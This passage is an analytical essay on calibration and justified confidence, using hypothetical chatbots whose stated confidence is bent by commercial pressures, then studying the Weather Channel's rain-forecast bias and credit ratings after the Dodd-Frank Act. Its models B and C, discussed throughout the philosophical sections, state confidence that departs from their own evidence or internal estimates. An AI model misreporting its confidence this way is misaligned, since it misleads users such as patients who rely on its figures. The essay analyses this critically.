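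Dunn gives an example that closely resembles models A and B. A doctor wants to know whether swollen fingers are broken. One method uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 70% chance of a fracture. A finer method also uses pain, and gives 50% when it is mild and 90% when it is severe. Of 100 patients, 50 have mild pain, and 25 of them have a fracture. The other 50 have severe pain, and 45 of them have a fracture. Both methods are perfectly calibrated on these patients. Dunn considers the crude method reliable only if it is no accident that 70% of the hospital's swollen fingers are broken. By the same reasoning, B is reliable if its users have some lasting reason to ask everyday questions half the time, but not if the even mix is a coincidence. Dunn would still recommend the finer method because it separates the cases better, which is a virtue distinct from reliability.

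His rules don't settle whether C is reliable, because they leave open whether commercial incentives are part of the process or part of its surroundings. If they are part of the process, they stay fixed and C is reliable. If they are part of the surroundings, C's reliability depends on how easily they could change, which differs from one user to another. Suppose the developer retrains the model four times a year, and each retraining has a 10% chance of upsetting the balance. The balance then has a 66% chance of lasting a year (0.9⁴) and a 28% chance of lasting three. A patient with one question today can ignore this risk, but a hospital signing a three-year contract for the same model can't.

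The weak point of the robustness view is deciding which changes should count. Every calibrated system fails under some change, and A would fail if everyday questions became harder without its evidence reflecting that. A critic can therefore always name a change that would break a model, so the verdict depends on estimates of how likely that change is, for which there may be little data. Foster and Vohra's forecaster is also a problem for the view. Their theorem covers every possible sequence of weather, so she stays calibrated through any change of climate as long as she keeps seeing the outcomes. She is more robust than any real forecaster, yet she knows nothing about the weather. A defender can sensibly amend the view to require that the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones also persist. Others will conclude that robustness is the wrong test, and that the problem with the forecaster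 is her lack of evidence.

### Stopped clocks and Mr Truetemp

Bertrand Russell describes a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the right time. His belief is true, but few people would say he knows what time it is. Model B is rather like the clock. Its stated confidence is 80% on every question, so it is calibrated only on a mix of questions where 80% of its answers are correct.

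A better analogy for Model C is a family's kitchen clock that keeps good time. One parent, who hates being late, sets it ten minutes forward. The other, who hates waiting around, doesn't know this and sets it back ten minutes. The clock is now always right, and its hands move with the time, unlike those of a stopped clock. It is much harder here than in Russell's case to deny that someone who glances at the clock knows the time, even though the clock would be wrong if either parent had left it alone.

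Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp case poses the opposite problem to the stopped clock. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and he is right, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer concludes that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. The problem is that he has no grounds for trusting the thought. It can't be luck, because the device works every time.

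The Truetemp case is a better argument for having a track record than for the process view's concern with how the record came about. People sensibly rely on thermometers, which can't give grounds for their readings either. If Mr Truetemp compared his thoughts with a thermometer for a month, he would have good reason to trust them without ever learning about the device in his head. The user of a well-tested chatbot is in much the same position.

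Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018) gives an example that bears more directly on origins ("credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief). Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that a sunny day followed about nine in ten days like today, while Halim is confident just because he really likes the sun. Only Aafira seems justified. This is the best argument for the process view, since their forecasts are identical and only the source can explain the difference in justification.

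But Halim would probably be just as hopeful on days when the signs pointed to rain, so his record would soon show that his confidence was unreliable. To test whether the origin of confidence matters by itself, we can imagine a third person whose record stays good. She studies the same days as Aafira. Every day, her love of the sun adds ten points to her confidence, and her habit of expecting the worst takes ten off. She is the human version of model C, and it is much less clear that she is doing anything wrong.

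### Whether two offsetting pressures form a reliable process

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman arrived at it partly through examples in which a belief's justification depends on its cause. The theory doesn't extend easily to credences, because a reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs, and a credence of 70% is neither true nor false.

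The average Brier score could serve as a substitute for truth, but Dunn argues against it with an example. A birdwatcher gives a 70% chance of a cardinal whenever she sees a patch of red in a tree, and 70% of such patches are cardinals. Another gives a 60% chance of a blue jay whenever he sees a patch of blue, although 95% of those are jays. His average Brier score is 0.17 and hers is 0.21. Lower is better, so he scores better even though he is badly calibrated. Dunn concludes that calibration is the better measure of reliability. In the same way, a model that liability pressure has made too cautious can outscore a well-calibrated one if its questions are easier.

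Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, thinks that calibration is too weak. A base-rate forecaster is calibrated, but her confidence is unjustified on any day when data she has ignored point strongly to rain. Tang therefore brings in the evidence a person actually takes into account, which he calls her ground, following the philosopher William Alston. As Pettigrew writes the condition, a credence of $x$ in a proposition $X$ is justified if

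$$P(X \mid \text{the person has ground } g) \approx x$$

Her credence must also fit all the evidence she has. Suppose she draws ball 73 from an urn in which half the balls are white, and sees that it is white. If she considers only the ball's number and gives a 50% chance that it is white, her credence fits the number but not what she saw.

Model B makes her mistake. Its 80% would fit if its only ground were that somebody had asked a question. But on an everyday question, B's evidence gives it an estimate of 70%, and the engagement push moves its stated confidence away from that estimate. A base-rate forecaster with no evidence about difficulty would state the same 80% and satisfy Tang's condition, so the two differ under his theory even though they have the same record.

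Model C meets the condition on every answer. When the evidence gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, C states 70%. Including the two pressures in the ground makes no difference, because answers with that evidence and those pressures are still right 70% of the time. However, Tang mentions a case of Goldman's which suggests that fitting the evidence isn't enough. Shirley makes a wild guess at how strongly her evidence supports a claim, and happens to guess correctly. Her credence fits the evidence but doesn't seem justified. C isn't guessing, since it would reach the right figure again on the next question. But nothing about the evidence explains why the two pressures are equal, so C's accuracy still involves a little luck, as Shirley's does.

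Whether C's process is reliable depends on how broadly we describe it. The same can be true of the process behind any belief, and philosophers call this the generality problem. In Pettigrew's example, he sees red cloth on his desk and becomes confident that it is there. His process might be to trust such experiences in any light, or to trust them less when the light is bad. The second is better calibrated, although both give the same result on this occasion.

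Described narrowly, C's process is this trained model answering questions. Its two opposing biases are equally strong every time, so the process is calibrated on every subject and reliable by Dunn's standard.

A broader description would be "stating what the evidence supports, plus a commercial push and minus a commercial pull", which covers other companies' models and later versions of this one. Suppose that across all these models the push is either 5 or 15 points, with equal chances, and the pull independently varies in the same way. The push and pull then cancel in half the models, while a quarter are ten points overconfident and a quarter are ten points underconfident. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on the 2,000-question test averages 0.05, and a user who picked one at random would have an even chance of getting a miscalibrated model.

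If an evaluator pools all the models' answers before measuring, the ECE drops to 0.025. At 80% stated confidence, the pool includes equal numbers of everyday answers from the overconfident models, which are right 70% of the time, and medical and legal answers from the underconfident models, which are right 90% of the time. The errors cancel across companies just as B's cancel across subjects. A process can therefore be described so broadly that it looks better than most people's experience of it.

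Pettigrew borrows a solution to the generality problem from the philosopher Juan Comesaña, who includes the ground of a belief in the description of the process that produces it. C's process on an everyday question is then "stating 70% on this evidence", which is reliable if answers with this evidence are right 70% of the time. Pettigrew shows that exactly the same credences are then justified under Dunn's and Tang's theories. C's credences are among them, and a change of incentives can't alter that. If the liability pull grew by ten points, C would state 60% on the same evidence. That new credence would be unjustified, but the earlier 70% would remain justified.

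This result is striking for theories that start from the causes of belief, but it doesn't strongly support C. The same formula is too generous, because a wishful thinker can satisfy it by moving to a sunny town. Halim would satisfy it if he lived somewhere with sun on nine days in ten and had no other evidence. His ground is that he likes the sun, which he does every day, and the sun shines on 90% of those days.

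The theories are also less clear about credences that are only slightly off. Tang thinks that a credence becomes less justified as it moves away from what the evidence supports, so a credence of 76% on an everyday question would be less justified than the correct 70% but more justified than B's 80%. Zhao (2022) argues in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence* that Tang's theory doesn't properly explain these degrees of justification, and looks to Alston's work for a way to fix it.

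Pettigrew accepts that Dunn and Tang may have picked out the right credences. His main complaint is that they can't explain why anyone should care about justification, because they don't connect it to anything of value. This Connection Problem, as he calls it, is the hardest objection for anyone who thinks that A deserves more trust than C purely because of where its confidence comes from. Choosing A over C makes no answer more accurate today. A defender could reply that evidence-based confidence would survive a change of incentives, but that is the robustness view. If she says that origin matters even when nothing ever changes, she has to explain what a patient loses by asking C.

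### Quality and consistency

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, quality is the match between forecasts and what happens, and value is the benefit to people who use them. A forecaster who privately thinks rain has a 70% chance, but announces 50% to avoid upsetting the organisers of a garden party, is inconsistent. Murphy uses examples to show that consistency directly affects both quality and value. In a passage that Brown quotes, he calls leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency".

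If the evidence estimate counts as a model's judgment, the model's inconsistency on each answer equals the net push. B is inconsistent by ten points every time. C is consistent because it ends up stating exactly the evidence estimate. Consistency in this sense therefore distinguishes C from A no better than calibration does.

The verdict changes if the two pressures act at different stages. Suppose engagement pressure raises C's internal estimate from 70% to 80%, and liability pressure lowers only its stated confidence, back to 70%. The forecast is now accurate, but only because C reports 70% when it estimates 80%, an inconsistency that Murphy would count as a fault. A developer who trained C to report its estimates sincerely would make it ten points overconfident. Developers therefore have reason to compare a model's internal estimates with its stated confidence before rewarding sincerity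 alone.

### Agreement about B and disagreement about C

| View | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only | Passes every test | Passes the overall calibration test, fails within each subject and has a worse Brier score | Passes every test |
| Robustness | Deserves trust while it is likely to keep reading the evidence correctly | Deserves trust only while the mix of questions is likely to stay even | Deserves trust only while push and pull are likely to stay equal |
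| Process | Deserves trust | Departs from evidence it has | Fits its evidence, but only because two pressures cancel |

Every view ranks B below A, so one can object to an offset across questions without first deciding which view is right. Even Dunn, who would call B reliable if the mix of questions were stable, would prefer A because it distinguishes the cases.

The dispute over C is narrower than it first appears, because the example stipulates that C's confidence is right on every kind of question. No user ever knows that about a real model, since real tests cover some subjects thinly. Suppose a test contains only 20 answers about children's medicines, all given at 90% confidence, and 18 are right. That matches the stated confidence exactly, but a model that was right only 80% of the time on this subject would still get 18 or more right about one time in five. A tester who judges by outputs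 alone can't rule that out from these answers. If she learns that the model's calibration on other subjects depends on two pressures being equal, she has a reason to doubt that they are equal here too, and to ask more questions about children's medicines before relying on the answers.

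## The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, published rain probabilities that departed from the evidence, reportedly for commercial reasons. In the mid-2000s, when it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only about 5% of the time. Meteorologists call this kind of exaggeration the wet bias. The usual explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sun.

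The Weather Channel's forecasts have one commercial bias rather than two that cancel, so they aren't a real-life example of model C. But anyone can compare them with the weather, which makes them a good test of how well a reader can correct a biased figure without knowing what caused the bias.

### Fourteen months of forecasts

The main evidence is Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). They copied forecasts from the company's website every day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They began with one city in each of the 50 states, then dropped eight because the nearest weather station was more than 20 km away. This left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts, made zero to nine days ahead. Each forecast gave the chance of rain or other precipitation between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and they checked it against hourly precipitation records.

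Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, and Bickel and Kim thought readers could take them at face value. Forecasts of 30% and below were not well calibrated, and neither were forecasts of 100%, which even one dry day proves wrong. The channel's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, which it gave 4,930 times. If those forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained on about 986 of those days, but it rained on only about 270, or 5.5%. The forecasts implied an 80% chance of a dry day, and 94.5% of the days were dry, so they were badly underconfident about dry weather.

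The average forecast chance of rain was too high at every lead time except seven days. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while rain fell 18.0% of the time. The gap was about three times as wide from April to September (26.2% against 17.6%) as from October to March (21.0% against 18.1%). The channel gave higher chances of rain in the warm months even though it rained slightly less often.

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain for more distant days. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. In same-day forecasts, however, it gave 50% more often than either 40% or 60%.

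### Viewers or software

These figures don't show why the forecasts exaggerated rain. The commercial explanation comes mainly from the statistician Nate Silver. In a 2012 magazine article quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), Silver writes that private forecasters cater to viewers at the risk of making their forecasts less accurate. He argues that people don't mind if a predicted shower never arrives, but they curse the forecaster when unpredicted rain ruins a picnic. He quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, who said that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage of his book that a reader posted on the economics website Econlib, Silver goes further and describes most commercial forecasts as biased, "and probably deliberately so".

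Rose's remark is a guess about how viewers would react to an unbiased forecast. He doesn't say that the company told anyone to exaggerate. In December 2007, when he was a meteorologist and software designer there, he had described a more technical process, which Bickel and Kim report in the conference version of their paper. Forecasters changed the percentages indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seemed to treat all of these as nearly equivalent. Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias at low percentages could be a by-product of this tool.

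The seasonal pattern is consistent with both explanations. People have more outdoor plans in summer, but forecasters also have the most reason to add isolated thunder then. The explanations could both be true, since a company has little incentive to fix a software quirk that produces forecasts its viewers prefer.

The Weather Channel's published chance of rain was the highest of the hourly chances between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The chance of rain at some point in those twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any one of them, so if the hourly figures were accurate, the published one would usually have been too low. The good calibration between 40% and 90% may therefore be partly due to errors that cancel, although Bickel and Kim didn't test this. Even then, the underestimate would have come from a shortcut in the arithmetic, with no sign of a commercial motive.

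The evidence of intent is better for the absence of 50% forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, say the company deliberately avoided 50% because it believed people would take it as a sign of ignorance. A 50% forecast would actually have been a strong claim, because it rained on only about one day in five.

An extract from Silver's book, which Cook posted in *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, describes for-profit forecasters flipping a coin to choose between 60% and 40%. The Weather Channel's eight-day forecasts don't look like the result of a fair coin, since the channel gave 40% on 1,255 occasions, less than a third as often as 60%. A fair coin would make some forecasts ten points too high and others ten points too low. These errors would cancel in the overall average, but neither the 40% nor the 60% forecasts would be well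 calibrated. All of the errors would come from a single motive, the wish to look decisive.

### The public forecaster's own bias

If viewers' resentment causes the wet bias, a public forecaster might avoid it. Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared the Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, and with CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. They collected almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations across the contiguous United States, from 1 November 2008 to 31 October 2010. The table shows their next-day results beside those from the earlier study.

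| Forecaster | Average forecast, October–March | Actual rate of rain | Average forecast, April–September | Actual rate of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | 22.9% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | 27.6% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |

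CustomWeather's rates of rain are higher because its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12.

The National Weather Service had a dry bias, which grew with the lead time. In the warm months, its three-day-ahead forecasts gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, and it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this bias may come from how it presented its forecasts. Its website showed no figure when the chance was 0%, and usually none when it was 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as 0% because they expected most readers to do the same. CustomWeather also understated the chance of rain, at every lead time in both seasons. So a profit motive doesn't always produce a wet bias, though Silver could reply that the pressure to overstate rain is weaker on a company that supplies businesses.

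The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the warm months were, on average, the least biased of the three services'. But their Brier score was 0.114, slightly worse than the National Weather Service's 0.110. Although the two services' forecasts cover different hours in much of the country, the National Weather Service also did better in the Northeast, where the hours match.

The Weather Channel's average forecast was close to how often it actually rained, partly because errors at different percentages offset each other. When it gave a 70% chance, rain fell 84% of the time, so its forecasts at some other percentages must have been too high. In a preprint that covers only the first year, Bickel and colleagues report that forecasts of 20% and below were still badly calibrated.

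### Correcting a forecast without knowing the cause

As Bickel and colleagues point out, anyone with their results could recalibrate the forecasts. A reader with the 2004–06 figures could take a same-day "20%" to mean 5.5% and leave anything from 40% to 90% alone. On the 20% forecasts, this lowers the Brier score from 0.073 to 0.052, a gain equal to the square of the error:

$$(0.20 - 0.055)^2 \approx 0.021$$

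The correction can also save money. Suppose an outdoor caterer can hire a tent for $100 a day, and rain without one costs her $1,000. A tent is worth hiring whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If she takes the 20% forecasts at face value, she hires a tent every time and spends $10,000 over 100 such days. If she reads them as 5.5%, she never hires one and loses about $5,500 to the rain.

A reader of the forecasts doesn't need to know whether viewers or software caused the bias, because the same correction works for both. This is a good argument for the output-only view, since a reader can remove any stable, measured bias, even one the forecaster added to please an audience.

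However, a correction can't recover information that the bias has destroyed. Suppose the company's program published a 20% chance of rain for some days when the chance was 2% and for an equal number when it was 9%. The caterer can work out that 20% means 5.5% on average, but she can't tell the 2% days from the 9% days using the forecast, so the correction restores calibration but not resolution.

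The correction also has to vary with season and lead time if the bias does. A 20% forecast may need one correction in July and another in January, and a next-day forecast may need a different one from a same-day forecast. Bickel and Kim had 169,000 forecasts, so they could separate seasons and lead times. Someone with records for a single town would soon have too few cases to divide this way.

### When the shading changes

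Suppose the Weather Channel stops exaggerating, so that it rains on 20% of the days when it forecasts a 20% chance. The caterer still reads that forecast as 5.5%, so she goes without a tent on 100 such days and loses about $20,000. If she had never learned about the bias, she would have hired a tent each time and spent $10,000. Her correction now costs her about $10,000, which is more than the exaggeration used to cost her.

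Such a change was quite likely. Bickel and colleagues attribute the channel's habit of avoiding certain figures to "easily changeable policies" rather than to the difficulty of forecasting. Bickel and Kim had already written in 2008 that they hoped the company would use their findings to improve. Anyone who used those findings to correct the forecasts was therefore assuming that the company would not act on them.

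The bias seems to have changed between the two studies. In next-day forecasts, the average exaggeration fell from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warm months and rose from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool months. A reader who kept subtracting 6.4 points from the warm-month forecasts would have made them almost six points too low on average. The cause is unclear. The company may have changed its methods, but the later study also covered many more places and collected the forecasts in the evening instead of around midday. By 2012, Silver was describing the channel's wet bias in the past tense, in a passage from his magazine article quoted in *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012).

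ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* (2020) later found an error in the opposite direction in forecasts for 1,108 places around the world from 2015 to 2018. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain one to five days ahead, rain fell 37% of the time.

This is weak evidence that the company had reversed its policy. ForecastWatch counted rain at any hour, while the earlier studies counted only rain in the 12 daytime hours that the channel's forecasts covered, and a longer period includes more rain. The other four forecasters it tested had similar results, with rain after 34% to 38% of their 20% forecasts, so the method of counting may explain much of the gap. The report, which ranks the channel's competitor AccuWeather first, is also hosted on AccuWeather's website. Even so, its figures are good reason to stop treating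 the channel's "20%" as 5.5%.

A defender of the output-only view can reply that the caterer should keep checking. In 100 forecasts of 20%, she should see five or six wet days if 20% still means 5.5%, and about 20 if it now means 20%, so 100 forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the change. But the channel gave 20% in only 28% of its same-day forecasts, so in one town she would need about a year to collect them. Meanwhile, it would help her to know what caused the bias, because a software quirk could disappear with the next update, but viewers will probably always mind when rain they weren't warned about ruins their plans.

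## Credit ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies work under two known, opposing pressures, and in July 2010 the US Congress deliberately strengthened one of them. An agency such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. S&P's grades run from AAA down to C, with D for bonds already in default. Bonds at BBB- or above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Comparing ratings from before and after the new law gives a rough test of what happens when someone strengthens one bias to offset another, which the Weather Channel's forecasts couldn't provide.

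### Who pays and who sues

The company or government that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* that agencies adopted this arrangement in 1974, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to copy their reports. An issuer wants a high grade because investors accept less interest on bonds they consider safer, and it can switch to a more generous agency. *Developments in Banking Law* (2013) says issuers and banks sometimes shopped around for the best rating. In 2007 and 2008, highly rated products built from mortgages and other loans defaulted on a huge scale, and many observers blamed inflated ratings.

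Fear of legal action pushes ratings down. Before 2010, agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions and therefore protected speech. An investor had to prove that the agency had known a rating was false or had recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an investor need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the bond properly. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to penalise agencies. If an agency's ratings of one class of bonds prove inaccurate, the SEC can suspend its registration for that class.

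In practice, these penalties apply mostly to ratings that are too high. An investor who loses money on an investment-grade bond has a reason to sue, but hardly anyone sues over a speculative grade given to a company that kept paying its debts.

### Correcting the average without correcting the grades

The Act could have improved ratings by making agencies investigate more carefully, which Dimitrov and colleagues call the disciplining hypothesis. Under their alternative, the reputation hypothesis, agencies lower their grades regardless of their information because low grades are safer for them. This hypothesis draws on a model by the economist Stephen Morris in which an adviser gives the politically acceptable recommendation whatever she believes, so the policymaker learns nothing from it.

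The two responses can produce the same average. Suppose an agency grades 100 bonds. Sixty are sound, with a 1% chance of default, and 40 are weak, with a 10% chance. To please issuers, the agency gives 20 of the weak bonds a high grade, so 80 bonds have high grades when only 60 should. The agency then lowers 20 grades out of fear of a new law. If it investigates and picks the 20 weak bonds it had overrated, every grade is right.

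But it might lower the grades of 20 sound bonds instead, perhaps because their issuers are in the news. It would still give 60 high grades and 40 low ones, which is the correct split, but investors would learn less from the grades than before. Before the change, 10% of the low-graded bonds would default, against 3.25% of the high-graded ones. Afterwards, the figures would be 5.5% and 4%.

Lowering every grade by one step would do much less damage, because investors could correct for it as the caterer did with the rain forecasts. They can't undo a change that mixes sound bonds with weak ones.

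### Lower grades and smaller price reactions

Dimitrov and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on 26,625 rating announcements for US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding banks and other financial companies. Of the announcements, 18,606 came before the Act and 8,019 after it. They measured how informative a downgrade was by how far prices fell around the announcement. Prices already reflect what investors know, so a downgrade that contains new information should move prices more.

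They also compared industries by Fitch's share of the ratings business. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn had earlier found that Moody's and S&P protect their reputations more in industries where Fitch is a weaker competitor, because they have more future profit to lose. If fear for their reputations explains the changes, the changes should be largest in those industries.

| Change after the Act | All industries | Quarter with the lowest Fitch share |
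|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price on a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | From 3.89% to 0.91% |

The odds in the table are adjusted for differences in companies' finances. Without that adjustment, the average rating rose from about BB+ to about BBB-, because companies were recovering from the recession. The claim is therefore that agencies gave lower grades than they would have given similar companies before the Act. For a company with a 45% chance of a speculative grade, multiplying the odds by 1.19 would raise that chance to about 49%.

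The increase in false warnings is largely another sign that agencies gave more low grades, which makes the result weaker than it looks. Dimitrov and colleagues count a false warning whenever a bond has a speculative grade and doesn't default within a year. But most speculative bonds don't default that quickly, even when the grade is right. If an agency correctly judged that 100 speculative bonds each had a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, about 95 of them would count as false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues still found an increase when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only grades of B+ or lower, but neither change solves this problem.

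The price reactions are better evidence of how informative ratings were, though they have problems too. The median fall in bond prices after a downgrade was 0.25% both before and after the Act. The average fall shrank because large reactions became rarer or smaller. Downgrades also became smaller, averaging 1.17 grades instead of 1.41. Dividing the average price fall by the average size of a downgrade gives 0.73% per grade before the Act and 0.56% after it. On this rough measure, the reaction weakened by about a quarter, compared with about a third without the adjustment.

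### The recession and other explanations

Congress passed the Act just after a severe recession, which could itself have made agencies cautious. Dimitrov and colleagues added measures of economic growth, share prices and expected profits to their analysis of grades and false warnings, and the results held. They also found lower grades and more false warnings after the milder recession of 2001, so some of the caution after 2010 may have been an ordinary reaction to a downturn. But the change after the 2001 recession had no link to Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades as strongly as before.

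The timing of the effect also supports their explanation. They found almost no change in the average grade when they treated the Act as starting in July 2009, when Congress had only a first draft with few provisions on ratings. The effect was larger with a December 2009 start and larger still with a July 2010 start. The results were similar when they included only companies rated both before and after the Act.

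Caution may not be the only reason downgrades became less informative. The Act also ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content of Credit Ratings* proposes that agencies therefore had less private information. Their downgrades could then be less informative to investors even if the agencies reported everything they knew.

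Dimitrov and colleagues say that Moody's and S&P inflated grades more in industries where Fitch was strong. After the Act, grades fell where Fitch was weak and didn't change significantly elsewhere. So the agencies may have left the most inflated grades in place and lowered others that needed less correction, much as model B is too confident on one subject and too hesitant on another. This is uncertain, however, because in the paper's main analysis, companies in the low-Fitch industries had better grades before the Act than comparable companies elsewhere, which is the opposite of what we would expect if grades elsewhere were more inflated.

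### Simple companies and complex ones

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a different conclusion by separating the financial crisis from the years before it. They studied 1,180 downgrades of US corporate bonds from January 2003 to May 2014, including those of financial companies. They expected the Act's effect to depend on how hard a company is to assess, since investigating a complex company costs an agency more. They measured complexity by whether the issuer was a financial company, how many lines of business it had, and how many regions it operated in. The table shows the average fall in bond prices around a downgrade.

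| Issuer | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-financial (simple) | 0.53% | 0.96% | 0.83% |
| Financial (complex) | 0.51% | 1.63% | 0.30% |
| Fewer lines of business (simple) | 0.53% | 1.28% | 0.73% |
| More lines of business (complex) | 0.46% | 2.33% | 0.10% |
| Fewer regions (simple) | 0.50% | 2.11% | 0.96% |
| More regions (complex) | 0.52% | 1.43% | 0.31% |

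After the Act, reactions were weaker than during the crisis in all six groups, but stronger than in the calmer years before the crisis in all three groups of simple issuers. When Jankowitsch and colleagues adjusted for differences between bonds and issuers, the change was 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points larger for simple issuers than for complex ones, depending on the measure. Complex issuers showed no significant change. Downgrades of simple issuers also became harder to predict from bond yields, which suggests that these downgrades contained more news.

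This choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. More than half of the "before" period in Dimitrov and colleagues' study falls within the crisis, when downgrades moved prices unusually far. They point out that the S&P 500 index averaged about the same before the Act (1,225) as after it (1,297), but an average over a boom and a crash can look normal even if neither was normal. However, Jankowitsch and colleagues didn't compare industries by Fitch's market share, so their results don't explain why the effects in the earlier study were concentrated in industries where that share was low.

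The later study also suggests that liability may not have caused the improvement. The Act told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, many of which had favoured investors who held highly rated bonds. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) presents a theory in which such rules always increase the volume of highly rated bonds, whether or not they make ratings more informative. The rules give investors a reason to want the high grade itself, so an agency can sell it without much investigation.

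Insurance companies and mutual funds continued to rely on ratings after the Act, so Jankowitsch and colleagues split the bonds by how much of each these investors owned. Downgrades of simple issuers became more informative among the bonds they owned less of, significantly so on two of the three measures of complexity, but there was no significant change among the bonds they owned more of. The new liability applied to both groups, so the improvement may have come mainly from weakening a reason to inflate ratings rather than from the new penalties. The evidence is tentative because the researchers couldn't identify the other owners, some of whom may not have been subject to the old rules.

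### State governments, which sued over low grades

In *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields*, Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant found that S&P gave US state governments higher grades after the Act. Grades also became more stable, with about one fewer downgrade a year for every ten states. The study followed 38 states from 2004 to 2014 and adjusted for debt, unemployment and other conditions. It left out Moody's and Fitch, which had publicly revised their scales for state and local governments in 2010.

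The size of the increase is uncertain. Johnson and colleagues say that a higher rating became 2.7 times as likely, but they seem to have calculated this with a method meant for logit models, and their model was a probit. The unadjusted grades changed little after the Act. The number of states with one of the top two grades rose from 14 in 2004 to 18 in 2009, before the Act passed, and was 19 in 2014. So the finding depends on the argument that grades would otherwise have been lower, given the state of the economy.

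Higher grades for states are consistent with the idea that agencies respond to legal risk, because lawsuits and the Act both pushed agencies away from their original bias against states. States had long complained that agencies graded them more harshly than companies with higher default rates. Between 2008 and 2013, sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued the agencies. The Act also required agencies to use each grade consistently across different kinds of bonds, which was close to what the states wanted.

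It is harder to say whether the new grades were more informative. Johnson and colleagues treat fewer rating changes as a sign of accuracy, but a grade that never changed would, like the base-rate forecaster's predictions, never reflect new information. Bond yields are better evidence. Each step down the rating scale was associated with a yield 0.105 percentage points higher before the Act and 0.139 points higher afterwards, so investors were apparently giving more weight to the difference between grades.

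### How far the lesson carries over

The corporate study by Dimitrov and colleagues suggests that a counter-pressure can correct the average level of a judgment while making it less informative. The invented example shows that this is possible, but the study's data don't show that it happened. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the sample gives no direct evidence that ratings were initially too high or that the lower ones were closer to correct. The finding that ratings became less informative also depends partly on treating the crisis as a normal baseline.

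Ratings can also become lower and more informative at the same time. Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. According to the Mike Ilitch School of Business, in *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, S&P's grades were lower than Egan-Jones's after the Act. Jankowitsch and colleagues cite her work as evidence that ratings became more informative. A change in the average grade therefore doesn't show whether an agency has become better or worse at distinguishing safer bonds from riskier ones, and an evaluator has to measure the two separately.

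Credit grades are only partly comparable to a chatbot's stated confidence, because they rank bonds and BBB doesn't stand for a particular chance of default in the way that "80% sure" stands for a chance of being right. Dimitrov and colleagues considered checking grades against estimated default probabilities, but decided that the results would be hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct probability for each grade. Without those probabilities, an analyst can't calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) or say that a grade is ten points too low, but can still test whether lower-graded bonds default more often. The ratings evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether a counter-pressure destroys information than whether it produces calibration.

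Price reactions also depend on investors' ability to adjust for an agency's motives. Professional investors compare a downgrade with company accounts, other agencies' grades and the bond's current price, and they can discount it if they think the agency is protecting itself. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually has nothing similar to compare its answer with. If liability pressure made the chatbot say "70% sure" about both its safest and its riskiest answers, she would probably take the figure at face value.

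## Climate models with compensating errors

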